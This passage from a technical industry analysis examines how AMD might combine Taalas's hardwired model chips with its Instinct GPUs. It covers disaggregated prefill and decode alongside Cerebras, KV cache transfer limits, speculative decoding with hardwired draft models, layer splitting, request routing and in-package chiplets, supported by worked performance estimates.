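AMD already adapts its accelerators to individual customers. It agreed to supply a custom GPU for Meta's first gigawatt, based on the MI450 architecture that the MI455X also uses. Shan and colleagues report that Meta's version has four compute dies instead of eight and six HBM stacks instead of twelve, with fewer memory layers per stack. That works out to about 144 GB of memory, a third of the standard capacity. In October, AMD still described Meta's deployment of this GPU as upcoming, according to 杨.

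Meta's infrastructure teams chose the smaller GPU for recommendation systems, the software that selects posts and advertisements. Shan and colleagues say TBD Lab, Meta's group for advanced language models, doesn't want it because it has too little memory and computing power. They expect little interest from other companies and warn that the choice will reduce AMD's sales to Meta. The risk would be greater with a hardwired chip.

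AMD could make Meta's GPU largely by leaving parts out of a package it had already designed. Building a customer's model into a chip's wiring would be a much bigger step. Still, the Meta agreement shows that AMD will make a separate product for one customer if the order is big enough, and that it already coordinates chip plans with Meta years ahead.

### Which Instinct generation could use Taalas technology

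AMD plans to release the MI500 series in 2027 and the MI600 series in 2028, each with its own Helios rack. Shan and colleagues expect the MI500 to connect 256 GPUs across three racks as closely as Helios now connects 72. AMD has promised new GPUs every year through 2030 but hasn't named any after the MI600. It presented this roadmap two weeks before it agreed to buy Taalas.

Designers of a large processor typically settle its architecture two to three years before launch and send the finished design to the factory about a year before. On that schedule, AMD can no longer put Taalas circuits into the MI500's silicon. The MI600's architecture is probably settled too, although AMD might still have time to add a separate Taalas chip to the package if the existing connections allow it. The first Instinct GPU designed around Taalas technology from the start would probably arrive in 2029 or later.

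AMD could also use Taalas's methods without hardwiring a model. Shan and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Rubin GPU has a feature for working with weights compressed to 3 bits, which could reduce how much the GPU has to read from HBM, and that the MI455X lacks this feature. Taalas has built a chip that uses 3-bit weights, and its engineers could help AMD add a similar feature to a later GPU with rewritable memory. AMD hasn't announced any such plan.

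A system of separate chips could come much sooner because it doesn't require a new GPU. AMD and Cerebras planned to combine their existing hardware in about five months. AMD could put HC1 or HC2 cards in an ordinary EPYC server, connect it to a Helios rack over the network and plausibly sell the combination in 2027. Giving Taalas chips the fast links that Helios GPUs use would take longer because Taalas would have to redesign the part of the chip that normally stays the same from model to model. Its first design of that part took more than two years.

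## Prefill on Instinct, decode on a second chip

The most discussed way to combine separate chips is disaggregated inference, which splits each request between them. A GPU processes the prompt, and a faster chip generates the answer. AMD hasn't announced such a split for Taalas chips, but by November 2026 Cerebras was running one commercially with Instinct GPUs.

### The path of one request

Routing software first picks a GPU and a decode chip with enough free memory for the conversation. The GPU runs all the prompt's tokens through the model and stores their keys and values (the KV cache) in its HBM. The last layer's output also gives the scores for the first token of the answer. The GPU sends that token and the KV cache to the decode chip, which copies the cache into its own memory and starts the next pass. Each pass adds one token's keys and values to the cache. When the answer ends, the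 chip frees the space for another conversation.

If the user asks a follow-up question, the GPU's copy of the cache lacks the keys and values for the previous answer, which only the decode chip has. The decode chip can send them back, or the GPU can recompute them by treating the answer as part of the next prompt. For a 400-token answer from Llama 3.1 8B, they take up about 52 MB. An MI455X could recompute them in less than a millisecond, so sending them back would save little time.

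### Why the two stages suit different chips

According to its specifications, the MI455X can carry out about 860 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from HBM. An 8-bit weight is one byte and takes two operations per token, so the GPU has to apply each weight to about 430 tokens before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed.

A 1,000-token prompt is well past that point, while a single conversation in decode supplies only one token per pass. An operator could batch 430 conversations, but the GPU would then also have to read 430 KV caches.

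A good prefill chip therefore needs a lot of arithmetic and only moderate memory bandwidth, while a good decode chip needs the opposite. Prefill leaves most of an MI455X's expensive HBM4 bandwidth unused. With a 10,000-token prompt, the chip spends less than 5 percent of the time reading weights. Nvidia once planned a specialised chip for prefill instead of decode. According to Tom's Hardware, the cancelled Rubin CPX would have handled prefill with cheaper GDDR7 memory and left decode to ordinary Rubin GPUs.

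### Moving the KV cache

At 131,072 bytes per token, a 1,000-token prompt for Llama 3.1 8B produces 131 MB of KV cache. A PCI Express 5.0 slot, a common server connection, carries about 64 GB per second in each direction, so the transfer takes

131 MB ÷ 64 GB/s ≈ 2 milliseconds.

A user wouldn't notice a 2-millisecond delay, and HC1 would then need about 59 milliseconds to generate a 1,000-token answer. But the delay is longer than the 0.8 milliseconds an MI455X would need to process the prompt with 8-bit arithmetic at its peak rate.

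The GPU can start sending the cache before it finishes the prompt. It computes the keys and values for the whole prompt one layer at a time, so it can send the first layer's while it computes the second's. Luu's *Disaggregated Inference, Part 2* recommends making this improvement first and notes that the serving system Mooncake already does it. With 16-bit arithmetic, prefill takes at least 3.2 milliseconds, so nearly all the transfer happens while the GPU is still computing. With 8-bit arithmetic, the GPU produces the cache faster than the link can send it, and the last of the cache arrives about 1.3 milliseconds after the GPU has finished.

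A prompt of 100,000 tokens produces 13.1 GB, which takes about 0.2 seconds to send. Prefill also slows down, because each token is compared with all the earlier ones, which adds about 2.6 quadrillion operations to the 1.6 quadrillion for the weights. At peak rates, the MI455X would need about 0.2 seconds for prefill with 8-bit numbers or 0.8 seconds with 16-bit numbers. The transfer would lengthen the wait somewhat, but an operator could accept that.

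### Fitting the cache on the decode chip

SRAM capacity is a much tighter limit at that length. HC1 has room for less than 1 GB, even on the most generous reading of its transistor count. In its manufacturing process, the memory cells for 13.1 GB would cover about 2,800 square millimetres, the area of three and a half HC1 chips with nothing else on them. Storing the keys and values in 8 bits would halve that area, but they still wouldn't fit.

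A Cerebras wafer has far more memory, 44 GB according to *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026). Storing Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits would leave about 28 GB for the KV cache, enough for two conversations of 100,000 tokens, or four with an 8-bit cache.

Adding HBM beside a hardwired chip would provide space for the KV cache but lose much of the chip's speed. To generate 17,000 tokens per second in a 100,000-token conversation, the chip would have to read 223 terabytes of KV cache per second. Even the MI455X's full memory bandwidth would limit it to about 1,800 tokens per second.

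Larger models may be easier to accommodate, because each chip stores only the cache for its own layers. DeepSeek R1 has an unusually compact cache of about 35 KB per token at 8 bits, so 100,000 tokens take 3.5 GB, or about 100 MB on each of 34 HC2 chips. HC1's 6,144-token limit implies about 0.4 GB of cache at 8 bits. If each HC2 chip had the same amount, the 34 chips could hold almost four 100,000-token conversations. Taalas hasn't published HC2's SRAM capacity, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that long prompts are a bigger problem for the small Llama model than for the large ones Taalas wants to build next.

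Newer models may help too. Chieng describes Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion weights, in which 69 layers use linear attention and 24 use standard attention. A linear-attention layer keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a growing list of keys and values, so only about a quarter of the model's layers add to the cache as the conversation gets longer.

### Two copies of the same model

The GPU and the decode chip must run the same model, because a model can't use keys and values computed with different weights. This is easy with a Cerebras system because its weights are rewritable, so an operator can load the same file on both machines.

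HC1's weights are permanent and use Taalas's own mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. If the GPU ran Meta's original 16-bit Llama, its keys and values would differ slightly from those HC1 would have computed. HC1 would then compare its own queries with keys from a more precise version of the model. Small errors in each layer feed into the next, so the mismatch could grow over 32 layers.

The effect on answer quality is hard to predict. The GPU's cache would represent the prompt more accurately, which might make up for some of the quality lost to quantization. But it might also make answers worse if Taalas had tuned the model to work with its own rounding errors. AMD would have to test this on long answers, where a small early error can change the rest of the answer.

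The safer solution is to give the GPU a copy of HC1's weights. A GPU can store each 3-bit or 6-bit value, with its scale applied, as a 16-bit number and multiply as usual. The copy takes 16 GB of the MI455X's 432 GB of memory. Only small rounding differences would remain, but the GPU's output would also have HC1's loss of quality. An operator could keep the original model on the same GPU for requests that never go to HC1.

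The GPU must also apply the same customer's LoRA adapter during prefill as HC1 does during decode, because an adapter on the key or value matrices changes the cache. When an operator updates an adapter, caches stored from the old version become unsuitable.

HC1 may also be unable to accept a cache from outside. Its chatbot only needs to move token numbers on and off the chip, so Taalas had little reason to build a fast path from the slot into the SRAM. If the path is missing, AMD would have to add it to the part of the design that stays the same between models.

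### What AMD and Cerebras have built

AMD's clearest precedent is its partnership with Cerebras, which makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer. AMD (2026) announced the partnership on 23 July, two weeks before the Taalas agreement. Under that plan, Helios racks handle prompts and long contexts, and Cerebras's Wafer-Scale Engine generates tokens. The companies said the combination would deliver up to five times as many tokens per second per watt.

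AMD and Cerebras calculated that figure by modeling the system's performance on Kimi 2.6, which has a trillion weights. They compared the combined system with Cerebras hardware alone at a similar speed per user. The comparison doesn't show how much better the combination is than Helios alone, which an AMD customer would want to know.

The Helios racks go first to Cerebras, which planned to install them in its own data centres and offer the service through Cerebras Cloud in the second half of 2026. In 권's account, AMD would instead build Cerebras chips into its own systems. Tom's Hardware reported in July that the companies hadn't explained how they would connect their machines.

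Cerebras announced the production service on 17 November, the day AMD completed its purchase of Taalas. According to *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026), AMD Instinct GPUs process the prompts and Cerebras CS-3 systems generate the answers. Talpade doesn't say which Instinct GPUs, so it's unclear whether the service uses Helios yet.

Cerebras measured the gain on 14 November, on a public service running gpt-oss-120b. Throughput per megawatt rose to five times its previous level when engineers switched in the GPUs, and Talpade reports no loss of generation speed. The measurement is better evidence than the July projection because it comes from live traffic, but it covers one model over about four hours. The published chart gives only the ratio, not the number of tokens or the power used.

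A fivefold gain is plausible if the wafers previously spent most of their time reading prompts. Suppose the GPUs add a quarter to the system's power, and their only benefit is to take prefill off the wafers. The wafers would then have to generate 6.25 times as many tokens as before, which means they previously spent 84 percent of their time on prompts. That could happen with agents that send long prompts and get short answers, but a service with short prompts and long answers would gain much less.

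Talpade says Cerebras intends to use disaggregated inference across hundreds of megawatts of its own and its partners' capacity by the end of 2027. Amazon Web Services, Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute have early access. Each partner can choose its own prefill hardware, so they won't necessarily buy AMD's.

Amazon (2026), for instance, announced in March that it would pair its Trainium chips with CS-3 systems and sell the service through Bedrock, its platform for AI models. On 1 December, NVIDIA announced a similar pairing of its GB300 racks with CS-3 systems. Cerebras planned to offer that version in its cloud before the end of the year, and installations in customers' data centres had already begun. NVIDIA and Cerebras also have a joint roadmap for 2027. AMD therefore has a working product with Cerebras, but not exclusive use of the Cerebras hardware that forms its faster half.

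### The software between the machines

Much of what Cerebras built is software AMD would also need for Taalas. Talpade lists four parts. One routes requests and tracks which machines are healthy. Another runs prefill with vLLM or SGLang, which already work on Instinct GPUs. A third runs decode on the wafers. The fourth, KV Portal, moves the caches by remote direct memory access, in which a network card writes into another machine's memory without involving its operating system.

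AMD could reuse the first two parts with few changes, or use its own ATOMesh for the routing. It would have to write the decode engine and the cache transfer for Taalas's hardware. Cerebras also offers partners a simulated decode machine to test against. It would be sensible for AMD to do the same, since developers could then prepare for a new hardwired chip during the months it is being manufactured.

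The split also creates new ways to fail. According to a Cerebras talk at QCon San Francisco, it raises throughput but turns inference into a distributed-systems problem. If a decode machine crashes halfway through an answer, its cache is lost, and a GPU has to rebuild it from the text. If the decode machines are full, finished caches pile up in the GPUs' memory.

### When splitting the work doesn't help

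Separating the stages can make a service slower. Modular, which sells software for running AI models, found that performance fell 20 to 30 percent when the workload was too small or the operator hadn't tuned the GPUs for the split. It also found that if a prompt was short, or the decode machine had already stored its opening, that machine could often process the prompt faster itself. In both cases there is so little prefill to do that transferring it takes more time than it saves.

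Changing traffic is another difficulty, because an operator has to decide how many machines to buy for each stage. In March, Cerebras's James Wang wrote that "disaggregated is ideal when you have large, stable workloads", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Wang added that most customers have mixed workloads, which still run best with both stages on the same hardware.

HC1's speed makes this problem worse. The table assumes that an MI455X reaches half its peak 8-bit rate during prefill and that each HC1 card generates 17,000 tokens per second. The last column shows how much data a card would have to receive to stay busy, assuming a 16-bit cache.

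| Prompt and answer, in tokens | HC1 cards one MI455X could supply | Data arriving at each card |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 37 | 2 GB/s |
| 5,000 and 1,000 | 7 | 11 GB/s |
| 1,000 and 100 | 4 | 22 GB/s |
| 5,000 and 100 | 0.7 | 111 GB/s |

The right number of cards per GPU varies by a factor of 50. If an operator bought 37 cards for each GPU and traffic then shifted to long prompts and short answers, nearly all the cards would be idle. In the last row, a dedicated 64 GB/s link could keep even one card busy only if the GPU halved the data by sending an 8-bit cache. That row is the closest to typical requests in the traffic study discussed earlier, which had prompts of thousands of tokens and answers of under 100.

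The problem is less severe for the GPUs. NVIDIA says operators of systems that combine its GPUs with Cerebras chips can move the GPUs between prefill and other work as demand changes, and the same should be true of Instinct. An idle hardwired card can't be switched to other work.

Cloudflare's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* describes software that estimates how many tokens each prefill and decode server is working on and distributes new requests accordingly. Cloudflare had to retune its configuration after a public launch changed the mix of prompts and answers. When it moved traffic to separate prefill and decode servers, the 90th-percentile time to first token fell, even as traffic grew. These results don't show what is gained by using a different kind of chip for each stage.

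### How much HC1 itself would gain

How much Taalas gains from GPU prefill depends largely on HC1's unpublished prompt-processing speed. If the chip processes prompt tokens no faster than it generates output tokens, moving prefill to a GPU would double its output rate when prompts and answers are equally long.

If different layers can work on different prompt tokens at once, HC1 can process a 1,000-token prompt in about 2 milliseconds, no longer than it would take to receive the finished cache over a 64 GB/s link. Using the GPU for prefill would then raise output by about 3 percent at most, and the operator would have to maintain two copies of the model.

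Longer prompts strengthen the case for a GPU only slightly. With a 5,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer, HC1 alone would take about 15 milliseconds in this faster way. If a GPU sent the cache at 8 bits, the card would need about 11 milliseconds, 5 to receive the cache and 6 to generate the answer. It probably couldn't receive the next cache while generating an answer, because its SRAM has no room for a second cache of that size. Conversations longer than 6,144 tokens don't fit at all.

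HC1 can probably process several prompt tokens at once, since each layer seems to have its own circuits. Simply copying the Cerebras arrangement would therefore do little for the present chip. The Cerebras wafers gained so much because prompts were taking up most of their time. For a later Taalas chip with more SRAM, or a group of chips running a large model, a GPU and its server could store the caches of paused conversations and send them back when a user returned, so the hardwired chips wouldn't have to process long histories again.

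### Taalas beside Cerebras, or in its place

AMD now has two possible partners for the same stage of inference, Cerebras and Taalas. Its July announcement describes Cerebras's part as "ultra-low latency" token generation, and Kovar's report on AMD's November earnings call describes Taalas's chips as specialised silicon for low-latency, efficient inference. Shan and colleagues compared the Cerebras deal with Nvidia's licensing of Groq technology, and LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) made the same comparison for the Taalas deal.

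AMD's public statements suggest that it leans towards keeping both kinds of chip. 박 reported Boppana as saying that customers need a range of hardware, which is consistent with keeping both but doesn't commit AMD to any division of work between them.

The technical differences are also a reason to keep both for now. A Cerebras system can load a new model and hold long conversations, and it is already working with Instinct GPUs. HC1 is much faster with Llama 3.1 8B but can't run any other model. An operator could use Cerebras for large or frequently changing models and hardwired chips for a small model with heavy, steady traffic and short prompts.

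HC2 could bring Taalas and Cerebras into direct competition. If Taalas can run a large open model at the speed it projects, with enough SRAM for long conversations, the main remaining advantage of Cerebras's wafer will be that its owner can change the model. AMD would then have a financial reason to prefer Taalas, because it owns Taalas outright, while Cerebras sells its own systems and now also works with Nvidia. Until HC2 exists and someone has measured its performance, AMD has little basis for dropping a partner whose hardware is already in production.

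## Draft models, split layers and combined chip packages

AMD could combine hardwired chips with Instinct GPUs in at least four other ways. A hardwired chip could draft text for a larger model on the GPUs to check, compute the fixed-weight part of each layer while the GPUs handle attention, or answer easy requests by itself. AMD could also put hardwired silicon inside the GPU package. AMD has announced none of these designs, and nobody has published measurements of any of them with a Taalas chip, so the speeds given here for hardwired chips are estimates.

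### A hardwired model that drafts for a GPU

This design would use speculative decoding. *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, a 2026 paper on its theory, describes the usual rule for checking a draft. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, then adds one token of its own.

Suppose the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and the small model drafts k tokens at a time. The first drafted token survives with probability a. The second survives with probability a², because the first must survive too, and so on. Counting the large model's own token, each check produces on average

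1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a) tokens.

With a = 0.8 and k = 8, each round produces 4.33 tokens on average. If a check takes 20 milliseconds, the large model alone generates 50 tokens per second. Adding a draft model that runs on a GPU at 2 milliseconds per token lengthens each round by 16 milliseconds, to 36, and raises the speed to 120 tokens per second. HC1 needs about 0.06 milliseconds per token, so it drafts eight tokens in about half a millisecond, and the speed rises to 211 tokens per second.

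| Tokens drafted per check | Average tokens per check | Tokens per second, GPU draft | Tokens per second, hardwired draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.44 | 102 | 121 |
| 4 | 3.36 | 120 | 166 |
| 8 | 4.33 | 120 | 211 |
| 16 | 4.89 | 94 | 233 |

Even an infinitely fast draft model could not exceed 250 tokens per second here, because at this acceptance rate a check yields at most five tokens on average. The GPU draft model peaks at 123 tokens per second, when it drafts about six tokens per check. The hardwired chip's peak would be nearly twice as high. The chip would help more if the large model were faster. If a check took 5 milliseconds, the GPU draft model would reach at most about 270 tokens per second, while the hardwired one would reach 790 when drafting eight tokens per check.

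AMD has already achieved a similar gain without a hardwired chip. Xu, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Speculative Speculative Decoding on MI300X*, ran Llama 3.1 70B on four of AMD's older MI300X GPUs. The model generated 52 tokens per second alone, or about 19 milliseconds per pass, and 138 with a 1-billion-weight draft model. The speed rose to 226 when they moved the draft model to a fifth GPU, which prepared the next drafts for several possible outcomes while the other four were still checking. A hardwired chip could replace the fifth GPU and draw about 200 watts instead of up to 750, but there is little drafting time left to save.

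The link between the chips would carry very little data. Eight token IDs from Llama's vocabulary fit in 17 bytes. When the software picks tokens partly at random, the exact acceptance rule may also need the draft model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, about 2 MB per draft, which a 64 GB/s link can send in 0.03 milliseconds. NVIDIA describes the same arrangement for its Groq chips, with each side keeping its own KV cache and only draft tokens crossing the link.

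HC1's small memory is a bigger problem, because the draft model needs a KV cache for every conversation. During a 20-millisecond check, HC1 can draft eight tokens for about 42 users, but its memory can hold only about three conversations of 2,000 tokens. An operator could give it only the last hundred or so tokens of each conversation, though the large model would probably accept fewer of its drafts.

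### AMD's results with draft models on GPUs

AMD's main draft-model method is currently EAGLE3, which trains a very small draft model that takes the large model's internal activations as input. AMD tested it on four MI355X GPUs with prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. Total output rose by a factor of 1.69 to 2.00 for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.38 to 1.79 for MiniMax-M2.5. For both models, the gain was largest with four requests at a time and smallest with 64. The prompts were random, so gains in a real service might differ.

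For the newer MiniMax-M3, *EAGLE3 Speculative Decoding on AMD Instinct GPUs* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first, second and third drafted tokens were kept 76, 56 and 43 percent of the time. A constant acceptance rate of 0.76 would predict 76, 58 and 44 percent, so the simple formula works well for short drafts. It may overestimate acceptance for long ones, since *PARD-2* (2026) describes acceptance falling at more distant positions. Each MiniMax-M3 check produced 2.8 tokens on average, ranging from 2.0 for role-play to 3.3 for code.

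SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 428B · Speculative Decoding* reports that an MI355X serving each user 104 tokens per second generated 2,260 tokens per second in total with EAGLE3 speculative decoding and 756 without it. A hardwired draft model therefore has to beat a GPU that already uses speculative decoding well.

AMD's timings suggest that faster drafting would help most with short prompts. With 1,000-token prompts, checking took only 14 percent of the models' running time and drafting took the rest. With 8,000-token prompts, checking took 59 percent, because the large model had to read a longer KV cache. If drafting took no time, the models would run about seven times as fast on the short prompts but only 1.7 times as fast on the long ones. It's surprising that such a small draft model took six times as long as the check on the short prompts. Software overhead is a likely cause, and AMD could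 reduce that without a new chip.

### When the large model changes

Each EAGLE3 draft model works with only one large model, and *Osprey* (2026) notes that each new large model requires another expensive round of draft-model training. A small general-purpose model is easier to reuse, provided it has the same vocabulary as the large one. HC1's Llama 3.1 8B could draft for the 70-billion and 405-billion versions of Llama 3.1, but these date from 2024. AMD would need to hardwire a small model from a newer family to draft for that family's large models.

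Updating the large model can sharply lower the acceptance rate, even when the draft model is from the same family. *FlexSpec* (2026) used an unchanged Llama-2-7B to draft for different versions of Llama-2-70B. The acceptance rate was 0.72 with the base version and 0.18 with a version tuned for code. In the 20-millisecond example, with eight drafted tokens, that drop would slow the hardwired system from 165 tokens per second to about 60. With the draft model on a GPU, the speed would be only 34 tokens per second, slower than using no draft model.

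An operator can't retrain weights in ROM but could adjust the draft model with a LoRA adapter. *Efficiently Aligning Draft Models via Parameter- and Data-Efficient Adaptation* (2026) proposes retraining only a small part of a draft model after an update. *When Drafts Evolve* (2026) proposes adjusting the draft model continuously during service, using the large model's decisions as feedback. HC1 has the rewritable memory for this in principle, but it's unclear how far an adapter could reverse a drop like the one in *FlexSpec*.

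The large model checks every drafted token, so errors from HC1's coarse quantization or an outdated draft model slow the output but don't lower its quality. This makes drafting one of the safest uses for a chip that can't be updated.

### Attention on the GPU, fixed weights on the hardwired chip

A second design would divide every layer between the chips. The hardwired chip would multiply by the fixed weights, and the GPU would store the KV cache and compute attention, the step that compares each new token with earlier ones. Harold cites a version from the Chinese industry commentator Yao Jinxin, in which Taalas-style hardware handles only the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Harold thinks the principle is sound but expects AMD to divide the work differently.

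This split would allow conversations as long as the GPU's HBM can hold, but the chips would have to exchange data twice in every layer. For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the hardwired chip would send a query, key and value (12 KB) and receive the blended values (8 KB). At 17,000 tokens per second, this is about 11 GB per second, which PCI Express could carry easily. But each token would need 64 crossings for the model's 32 layers. At an assumed 1 microsecond each, the crossings alone would take 64 microseconds, longer than the 59 microseconds HC1 now needs for the whole token.

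*Should You Split Decode?* (Hadidi, 2026) puts the delay per hop at 0.5 to 2 microseconds on fast links between nearby chips and about 4 microseconds on the wider data-centre network. The table adds the delay from the crossings to HC1's current 59 microseconds. Its 0.1-microsecond figure for two chips in one package is an assumption.

| Delay per crossing | Total for 64 crossings | Highest speed for one user |
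|---|---|---|
| 0.1 microseconds | 6 microseconds | 15,300 tokens per second |
| 0.5 microseconds | 32 microseconds | 11,000 |
| 1 microsecond | 64 microseconds | 8,100 |
| 2 microseconds | 128 microseconds | 5,300 |
| 4 microseconds | 256 microseconds | 3,200 |

These speeds leave out the GPU's own work. A GPU typically needs a few microseconds just to start a routine. If attention took 5 microseconds per layer, a system with 1-microsecond crossings would generate about 3,500 tokens per second. An MI455X alone with 4-bit weights would generate an estimated 1,000 or so, but the split system keeps this large lead only in short conversations. With 100,000 tokens of context, reading the KV cache takes 0.56 milliseconds per generated token in either system. Before any GPU overhead, adding the second chip could then raise the speed from about 1,360 tokens per second to about 1,460, a gain of 7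 percent.

Operators already split layers this way between GPUs. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) describes an early production system, and Hadidi cites a ByteDance report of nearly 10,000 GPUs used this way. These systems hide much of the delay by dividing the batch into smaller groups, so that one group's data can travel while the chips work on another's. According to *Analytical Provisioning for Attention-FFN Disaggregated LLM Serving under Stochastic Workloads* (2026), this usually takes at least three groups, and the groups fall out of sync as conversations grow and attention takes longer. Grouping maintains total output but doesn't reduce the delay for any one token. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) raises a related objection, that each layer adds two transfers to the critical path of a step whose speed is already limited by delay.

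Rearranging the model might reduce the waiting. *Q-First* (2026) puts all the fixed weights on one accelerator and the KV cache on another, which is almost the same as the split between ROM and HBM. It makes the next layer's query available early, so both accelerators can work at once. In an ordinary Llama model, the next query depends on the current layer's result, so a developer would have to train or adapt a model for this arrangement before AMD hardwired it.

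Moving DeepSeek R1's experts, which take up about 330 GB at 4 bits, to hardwired chips would leave an MI455X with room for about 120 conversations of 100,000 tokens instead of 26. But holding those experts would take at least 33 HC2 chips, whereas one more MI455X would add 432 GB and could run other models too. The hardwired chips would have to be faster to justify their use, but this design needs 116 crossings between them and the GPU per token.

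Hadidi's results are also discouraging. Hadidi compared this split with separating only prefill from decode, using projected future models and accelerators under a fixed power budget. The extra split changed useful output per kilowatt by between −10.4 and +8.1 percent when each system used one type of chip, and allowing different types changed little. The main comparison included Groq trays that hold about 4 billion 8-bit weights and draw 3 kilowatts, but no hardwired chips. One HC1 holds 8 billion smaller weights and draws 200 watts. A hardwired chip might therefore do better than Hadidi's results suggest, but AMD would need to build one that can send and receive data in the middle of every layer, because HC1 was designed to exchange only tokens.

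### Easy requests to the small model, hard ones to the GPUs

AMD could run separate models on the two kinds of chip instead of sharing one model between them. Routing software would send easy requests to a small hardwired model and the rest to a large model on the GPUs. Only text would cross the network, so a slow connection would be enough.

Published tests show that such routing can work, but how well depends heavily on the task. *RouteLLM* (2024), by Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, trained routers to choose between GPT-4 and a smaller open model. The routers cut costs by more than 85 percent on a chat benchmark but by only about 35 percent on school mathematics, while keeping 95 percent of GPT-4's performance. *Hybrid LLM* (2024), by Ding, Mallick and colleagues, made up to 40 percent fewer calls to the large model with no drop in quality. Both tests used models that are now old, and neither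 involved a hardwired chip.

Most of the saving comes from using a smaller model, whatever chip runs it. Suppose a large model costs $1 per million tokens and a router sends 40 percent of the tokens to a small model. Running the small model on a B200 at half utilization, for 28 cents per million tokens, would lower the average cost to 71 cents, a saving of 29 cents. Running it on a hardwired chip for half a cent would lower the average to 60 cents, saving another 11 cents.

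The hardwired chip has a clearer advantage in speed. HC1 can write a 1,000-token answer in 0.06 seconds, so the system could run it first on every request that fits. The large model would then read that answer as part of a prompt and write its own only if the first was poor. If the large model takes ten seconds to answer, a failed attempt adds almost nothing to the wait. The large model still has to recognise poor answers and do some prefill for each attempt.

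HC1's current model would limit how much traffic a router could send to the chip. If its quality is close to that of a model with 1.7 billion weights, as Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimated, it could reliably handle mainly narrow tasks such as sorting messages or extracting names and dates. The service's 6,144-token limit also rules out most of the coding-agent requests that SemiAnalysis recorded. If a conversation starts easy and becomes hard, the GPU has to process the whole history before it can take over.

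AMD already has part of the software it would need in ATOMesh, which can send requests to different inference programs, according to AMD (2026). Judging how hard a question is would be a new function, and AMD would need to test it on each customer's traffic.

### Hardwired silicon inside an Instinct package

Putting the hardwired circuits in the GPU's package would remove most of the link delay. AMD could do this by replacing one or more of an Instinct GPU's dies, or chiplets, with a hardwired one. It would also have to let the chiplets signal each other directly, because starting a normal GPU routine in every layer would take far longer than sending the data between chiplets.

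AMD can already change part of a chip package without redesigning all of it. AMD (2025) told investors that for the MI430 it had replaced the main compute chiplet with one better suited to scientific computing. The replacement is still programmable, unlike Taalas's hardwired chips.

Space is the main constraint. At HC1's density, a chiplet of 150 square millimetres, an assumed size, would hold about 1.5 billion weights. If HC2 fits 20 billion weights into HC1's area, the chiplet would hold 3.7 billion, which is enough for a draft model. DeepSeek R1 would need more than 180 such chiplets. A draft model also suits the chiplet because it could keep its KV caches in the GPU's HBM, which would solve HC1's memory problem.

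Once customers stopped using the hardwired model, the rest of the GPU would still work, but without the computing power that the chiplet had displaced. AMD would take on more risk before the sale because it would have to commit expensive HBM and packaging capacity to a version that suits only some customers, and it couldn't turn unsold units back into standard GPUs.

### Did AMD mainly buy a way of designing chips?

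Futurum calls the inference product "the cover story" for the purchase. Its analyst thinks AMD mainly wanted the automated process that turns weights into a chip design, and a team that knows AMD's GPUs well enough to decide which operations should stay programmable. The result might be a "customer-optimized quadrant of a GPU". Futurum doesn't assume that the HC1 line will continue.

The argument depends on Futurum's wider forecast that AI work will split into more specialised segments while software agents make chips cheaper to design, so that more segments become large enough to cover the cost of custom chips. Futurum cites AMD's custom GPU for Meta as a precedent.

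AMD's statements support parts of this. AMD praised Taalas's engineers and promised to bring the technology into its accelerator roadmap, which could mean a hardwired section of a future GPU. But AMD has never mentioned Taalas's design speed or said it will use the process to customize GPUs. If AMD wanted only the process, it had little reason to promise combined systems with Instinct GPUs or, as 박 reported, to repeat that promise in November.

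Futurum's argument also has a technical gap. Taalas's two-month schedule depends on having a finished base design. A GPU with a hardwired section would first need a new base, and Taalas's first one took more than two years. AMD could then change the model in that section quickly, but it would not necessarily design other custom parts any faster. Meta's GPU is also weak evidence, because AMD made it largely by leaving components out. Futurum itself reports that AMD is still evaluating the design agents.

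The founders may also know less about AMD's current designs than Futurum implies, because they spent about a decade elsewhere and AMD has since changed its GPU instruction set. Futurum's reading is more convincing as an account of what AMD could do with Taalas in the long run than as an explanation of why AMD keeps promising combined systems. The payment terms might show whether Futurum is right. Up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions that the published accounts don't describe, and conditions tied to product sales would count against Futurum's view.

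### How the four designs compare

The dates below are estimates based on AMD's roadmap and the time Taalas needed for HC1.

| Design | If customers change models | Engineering effort | Earliest likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing easy requests | GPUs can take all the traffic, but the hardwired cards sit idle | Mostly software | 2027 |
| Hardwired draft model | Answers stay correct but arrive more slowly | New software, a chip for each model family, more memory to serve many users | 2027 for a trial, 2028 for wide use |
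| Attention on the GPU | The hardwired part becomes useless, and GPUs need memory for the whole new model | A new base chip, very fast links, closely coordinated software | 2028 or 2029 |
| Hardwired chiplet | The chiplet becomes useless, but the rest of the GPU still works | A new chiplet and package, with changes to the GPU | 2029 or later |

Routing is the easiest to build, but customers could do it without AMD by connecting any company's small-model chip to any company's GPUs. Drafting ties the two chips more closely and is least affected by the weaknesses of a hardwired model, so it is the stronger candidate for the "system-level solutions" AMD has promised. A chiplet fits AMD's other promise, to add the technology to its accelerator roadmap, and the most practical first version would probably hold a draft model too. Splitting every layer between separate chips looks like the weakest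 of the four options, because it needs nearly as much new hardware as the chiplet and loses much of its speed on the link between them.

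## Nvidia's pairing of GPUs with Groq technology

Nvidia already has a combined system of the kind AMD has promised. Its Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 inference chips that works beside a rack of Nvidia GPUs. The chip design comes from Groq, a startup that made a deal with Nvidia worth roughly $20 billion in December 2025.

### What Nvidia paid for

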